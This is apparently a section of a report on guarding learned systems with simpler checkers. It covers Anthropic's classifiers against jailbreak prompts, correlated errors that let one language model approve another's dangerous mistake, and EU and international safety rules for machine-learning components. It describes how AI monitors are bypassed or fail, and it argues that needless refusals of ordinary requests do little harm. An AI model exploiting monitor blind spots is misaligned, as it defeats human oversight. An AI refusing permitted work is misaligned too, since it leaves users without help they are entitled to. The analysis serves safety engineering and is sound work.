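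Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that screen users' prompts and the model's answers. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content and used language models to turn it into training examples. It tested the classifiers on 10,000 artificial prompts designed to get past the model's own safeguards. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that refused 0.05 percent of real traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computation of a comparable earlier classifier.

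These results are good, and much better than those of the broader Claude Code monitor in Tether's tests. As with any checker for a rare hazard, most refusals could still be mistakes. That may be acceptable, because a needless refusal does little harm and a missed weapon could kill thousands of people.

The classifier makes a narrow decision, but its input can be any text in any language. Engineers can prove that a program enforces a £100 limit on every possible payment, because the limit itself defines which payments are allowed. But nobody has a definition of "helps someone make a chemical weapon" that a proof could use, so the classifier learns from examples. Its error rate is measured on a particular set of texts and may change when the subject, the users or the main model changes.

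The problem remains when the classifier is placed inside an exact rule. "Never send a reply that the classifier marks as dangerous" is state-decidable, and a short program can enforce it perfectly, but the classifier is then part of the trusted base. On a scale from 0 to 7, Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications that combine formal logic with learned concepts at level 4, and ordinary-language instructions interpreted by a black-box AI at level 2.

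Theoretical work also suggests that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter with much less computing power than the model it screens cannot catch every harmful input.

### When different models make the same mistakes

Dalrymple and colleagues mention that developers could add a second classifier from a different company to make up for the first one's errors. The gain is large only if the two classifiers fail independently, and Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did not fail independently.

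*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar the mistakes of different language models are. It compares pairs of models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions, focusing on the questions that both models got wrong.

| | First set of answers | Second set of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
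| Pairs that chose the same wrong answer | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if they picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when their companies and designs were different.

Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would often choose the same ones. For a checker, though, it matters little why two models share a mistake.

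The 60 percent figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. A checker that only allows or blocks can be wrong about a dangerous action only by allowing it, so the rate that matters is how often two checkers allow the same dangerous action. Kim and colleagues' averages do not give this rate, but one of their examples does. A model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions and gave the same answer to almost every question, so each model's own error rate must also have been about 22 percent. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 5 percent of the questions. This was an extreme pair, and Kim and colleagues know of no public explanation for the similarity.

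Shared mistakes also affect models that grade other models. Kim and colleagues had a strong model grade other models' answers by comparing them with its own. It overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. Similarly, a language model that checks another's work can approve a dangerous action if both make the same mistake.

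In a further experiment, 20 simulated employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of the applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent. Some of the gap may reflect applicants who were unsuited to the job rather than error, but it still shows how little variety 20 choices of model can provide.

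A second model can still catch mistakes that the first one misses, but developers have to test the two together on the hazard in question to know how many. Picking the two most accurate models available may reduce mistakes overall, but the two models' remaining mistakes will tend to overlap.

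## Where laws and standards draw the line

A factory can protect its workers with a simple sensor that stops a machine or with a learned model that recognises people. Regulators have to decide whether the model needs stricter scrutiny because it is learned, or whether scrutiny should depend only on the consequences of a failure and the evidence that one is unlikely. European machinery law singles out machine learning, while the requirements in the aviation standard for run time assurance mostly don't depend on how developers made the main system.

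### Two guards for one machine

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers factory machines and their safety components, but not most cars and aircraft, which fall under other laws.

For example, if a robot arm stacks boxes, the Regulation requires that nobody can reach its moving parts while they move, and that the arm stops if any part of its guard fails.

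The manufacturer could use a light curtain, a row of infrared beams across the entrance that stops the arm when something breaks a beam. The curtain has to be far enough away that the arm stops before a person can touch it:

distance ≥ approach speed × stopping time + allowance

Engineers commonly assume an approach speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop and a hand could get 0.13 metres past the curtain before breaking a beam, the curtain must be at least 0.61 metres from the arm. A technician can check this with a tape measure and a timer. The curtain's drawback is that it also stops the arm when a box breaks a beam.

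The manufacturer could instead use a camera and a learned model that detects people. This guard could ignore boxes and detect someone already standing inside the beams. But the model, like a car's perception system, is much harder to verify than the curtain.

Both guards have to meet the same safety requirements. The difference is in who may confirm that they do.

| | Light curtain | Learned person detector |
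|---|---|---|
| Category | Devices that detect people | Safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning |
| Can the manufacturer assess it alone? | Yes, if it follows official European standards that cover every relevant requirement | No |
| What an outside body would assess | The design, the manufacturer's quality system or each unit, if no such standards apply | The design, the manufacturer's quality system or each unit, in every case |

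If the manufacturer builds the detector into the arm instead of selling it separately, the compulsory outside assessment covers only the learned system.

A manufacturer could also keep the light curtain as the guard and use the camera only to slow the arm when someone approaches, which would reduce sudden stops. The camera would then arguably perform no safety function, so it would not need outside assessment on that ground. The Regulation therefore gives manufacturers a reason to put a conventional checker around a learned model, as in Simplex, although it does not mention that design.

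### What counts as "self-evolving"

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term clearly covers a detector that keeps learning in the factory, but many developers train a model once and then freeze it, and it is unclear whether the term covers those models.

Cristal Standards (2025), which publishes compliance guidance, argues that frozen models count too, because training gave them behaviour that is hard to predict and freezing them does not change that. On this reading, most safety components that use machine learning need outside assessment.

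The text also gives some support to a narrower reading, under which a frozen detector might belong in the same category as the light curtain. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards that could arise from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after sale, and a frozen model does not evolve once it is sold.

For now, the choice between the two readings may make little practical difference. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, notes that no official standards for AI exist yet under the Regulation. Without standards that cover all the requirements, the manufacturer of a frozen detector would need an outside assessor under either reading.

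The European Union also limits what a learning machine may do. The machine must not change its own settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase, and it must stay within its defined task and space. A simple program could enforce the space limit by comparing a robot arm's position with a fixed boundary. The task limit is harder to enforce unless someone can list the permitted movements.

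### IEC 61508 and the role of AI

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. It grades these functions by safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 requires less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 requires less than one per 100 million hours.

*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the 2010 edition does not recommend AI above SIL 1. Developers can still use AI above that level if they justify it to an assessor. The standard's entry is specifically about AI that corrects faults, so it is a poor guide to cameras that detect people.

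ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, offers a more detailed scheme that first sorts uses of AI by the AI's role. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report's text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The examples here apply the scheme to the robot arm.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in the safety system | A learned detector decides when to stop the arm |
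| A2 | Works in the safety system without making its decisions | A learned program looks for signs of wear in the light curtain |
| B1, B2 | Helps only during development | AI helps to write the guard's software |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned planner affects how often the guard has to act |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | Engineers isolate the planner from the guard |

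The scheme then sorts the technology by how well engineers can assure it. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing, and no known method reduces the risk of Class III enough. One system can contain components from several classes. For example, the ordinary code library that runs a neural network might be in Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be in Class II or III.

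At levels A1 to C, the scheme has no adequate way to assure Class III technology. At level D, developers can use any class, including a model that keeps learning, because the system's safety does not depend on that technology. A network that nobody can explain may therefore plan the arm's work, as long as engineers can verify the guard and have isolated the network from it.

Level C is easy to overlook. Suppose the light curtain fails one time in a million when it should stop the arm for a person. If it has to stop the arm once a day, it will fail about once in 2,700 years. If a new planner moves the arm in a way that requires 100 stops a day, the curtain will fail about once in 27 years. The planner has made the factory 100 times more dangerous, even though the curtain is as reliable as before.

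The Bureau of Indian Standards text allows a monitor to use AI itself if developers can justify its independence from the main system. It also warns that a checker with simple limits can be so restrictive that the learned controller behaves like the checker, which removes the reason for using a learned controller. On redundancy, it describes separately trained models as unlikely to fail on the same cases, contrary to what Kim and colleagues found for language models.

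The next edition of IEC 61508 uses the same three classes. A draft from BSI, the British standards body, applies the standard to Class I software and combines it with ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to the technical report, for Class II software. This changes the criterion from whether a system uses AI to whether engineers have methods for assuring it.

Neither the new edition of IEC 61508 nor TS 22440 was finished at the last recorded stage. DPS's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a listing from Albania's standards body, shows the software part of IEC 61508 entering its final approval stage on 1 June 2026. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project listing, the first part of TS 22440 will set requirements for both AI within safety functions and conventional functions that guard AI. ISS's *Artificial intelligence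 — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a Serbian listing, shows that the third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. The new edition of IEC 61508 could therefore be published before the full set of documents that developers need for Class II software.

### What the aviation standard asks of each part

ASTM F3269 defines components by their role. A "complex function" is software that developers cannot assure by the usual methods, whether or not it uses machine learning. An unmanned aircraft that surveys farmland illustrates what each component has to establish.

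| Part | Job in the survey aircraft | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | A learned planner chooses the route | The other parts can contain it, whatever route it chooses |
| Safety monitor | Compares the aircraft's position and speed with the edge of its permitted area | It detects every approach to the edge early enough, using trustworthy data |
| Recovery function | Turns the aircraft back and makes it circle | It works from every state in which the monitor might trigger it |
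| Switch | Gives control to the recovery function | The planner cannot block or delay the change |

The monitor takes on the planner's assurance level, so a learned monitor would need the kind of evidence that developers could not produce for the planner. This requirement already favours a simple monitor, such as the one in Auto GCAS, so the standard does not need a special rule against machine learning.

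Following the standard is not enough to certify an aircraft, and regulators are still developing their own rules for machine learning. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA distinguishes models that engineers freeze before use from models that keep learning in service, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency puts more emphasis on how much authority a model has. In November 2025 it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, initially for systems that assist people or work alongside them.

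When the European Commission writes rules on AI safety components in aircraft, it must also consider the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Those requirements do not apply to aircraft directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the Commission's duty to consider them to more kinds of aviation rules.

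### Safety components in the AI Act

The AI Act does not cover programs that only follow rules written by people, so it does not apply to an ordinary light curtain. A learned system is "high-risk" if it is a product or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires outside assessment of that product.

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that only improve convenience or efficiency do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

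The learned person detector clearly qualifies because its purpose is to protect people. The planner is a harder case because its purpose is efficiency, but a bad plan could swing the arm into someone. If an independent light curtain would stop the arm first, the manufacturer can argue that a planning failure endangers nobody. A checker might therefore keep the planner out of the high-risk category, but the definition does not specify whether to judge the failure with the guard in place or without it.

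The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. People must be able to understand a system's limits, notice problems, override its output and stop it. The Omnibus did not change this requirement. Oversight can work well for a system that reviews job applications, but a supervisor cannot notice a mistake and stop a robot arm within 0.3 seconds. The Machinery Regulation accounts for this by treating an emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

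The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a high-risk system robust. A developer can therefore use an independent checker as evidence of robustness, but must still provide human oversight and meet the Act's other requirements.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Unchanged |
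| AI Act's high-risk rules for uses it lists, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Machinery is now handled separately. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, Germany's commission on occupational safety and standards, reports that this change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. Supporters wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on the requirements the Commission writes.

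From January 2027, a learned guard will therefore need outside assessment, but the detailed requirements for its AI may not apply for another 18 months. Until standards specific to machinery exist, manufacturers can use standards adopted under the AI Act to show that they comply.

### Classifying by technology or by consequence

The case for classifying by technology is that learned systems are hard to assess, whatever their developers intend. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* explains that a deep-learning system is too complex to describe fully, which makes it difficult to evaluate completely. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify and validate such systems in critical applications. Classifying by technology also lets a regulator require outside scrutiny before accidents reveal which products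 need it.

The EU also requires outside assessment for reasons other than the technology a machine uses. The Machinery Regulation's list also includes vehicle lifts and cartridge-powered nail guns. A category is listed if it poses a serious risk and meets at least one further condition, such as repeated serious accidents, a lack of suitable standards, or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology. The Commission can move a category to the less strict list as knowledge improves. Machine learning is therefore listed partly because evidence is missing, and the stricter treatment need not be permanent.

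The US Food and Drug Administration instead classifies medical devices mainly by their intended use and risk, so devices that use machine learning have no separate class. The agency does handle model changes separately. A manufacturer can get advance approval of a plan for updating the model and testing each update, then make those changes without a new application. Utah also focuses more on consequences in its prescribing pilots, limiting which drugs the AI may order.

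Classifying systems by the consequences of failure also covers dangerous conventional software. MCAS used no machine learning, so a special category for learned systems would not have covered it. Boeing did classify MCAS by consequence, but it underrated the hazard. The classification depends on the quality of the hazard analysis, which the manufacturer usually does. Outside assessment is useful here too, because an assessor can question an optimistic rating.

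### When the simple guard protects fewer people

Preferring simple checkers could lead to deaths if people do not use them as intended. Suppose workers enter the robot arm's area a million times across many factories. The light curtain fails on one entry, but boxes trigger it so often that staff switch it off for 1,000. The learned detector misses a person on 100 entries, but it ignores boxes, so staff leave it on.

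| Guard | Entries with the guard off | Entries the guard misses | Total unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | 1,000 | about 1 | about 1,001 |
| Learned detector | 0 | 100 | 100 |

With these invented figures, a rule that allowed only the curtain would leave ten times as many entries unprotected. Using both guards would be better still, because the detector would stay on during the 1,000 entries without the curtain. It would miss about 0.1 of those 1,000 entries on average, if people are no harder to detect on those occasions.

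The Machinery Regulation permits both designs that use the detector, but a manufacturer might choose the curtain alone to avoid the cost and delay of outside assessment. An assessor who treated "not recommended" as a ban could also reject the detector. The European Union requires guards to be hard to bypass, which should reduce how often staff switch the curtain off but would not make it better at telling people from boxes.

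Testing could show whether the detector is good enough. To be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 people, the manufacturer needs about 30,000 test entries without a miss. This is feasible, but the tests must include people who are crouching, carrying boxes or partly hidden, and the manufacturer would have to repeat them after retraining the model. Showing that the detector matches the curtain's failure rate of one in a million would take about three million entries without a miss.

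The same detector could be a bad choice for a metal press. An operator who reaches into the press 3,000 times a day, 250 days a year, makes 750,000 reaches a year, and the detector would miss about 75 of them. A press has no passing boxes to trigger a light curtain, so the operator has much less reason to switch the curtain off.
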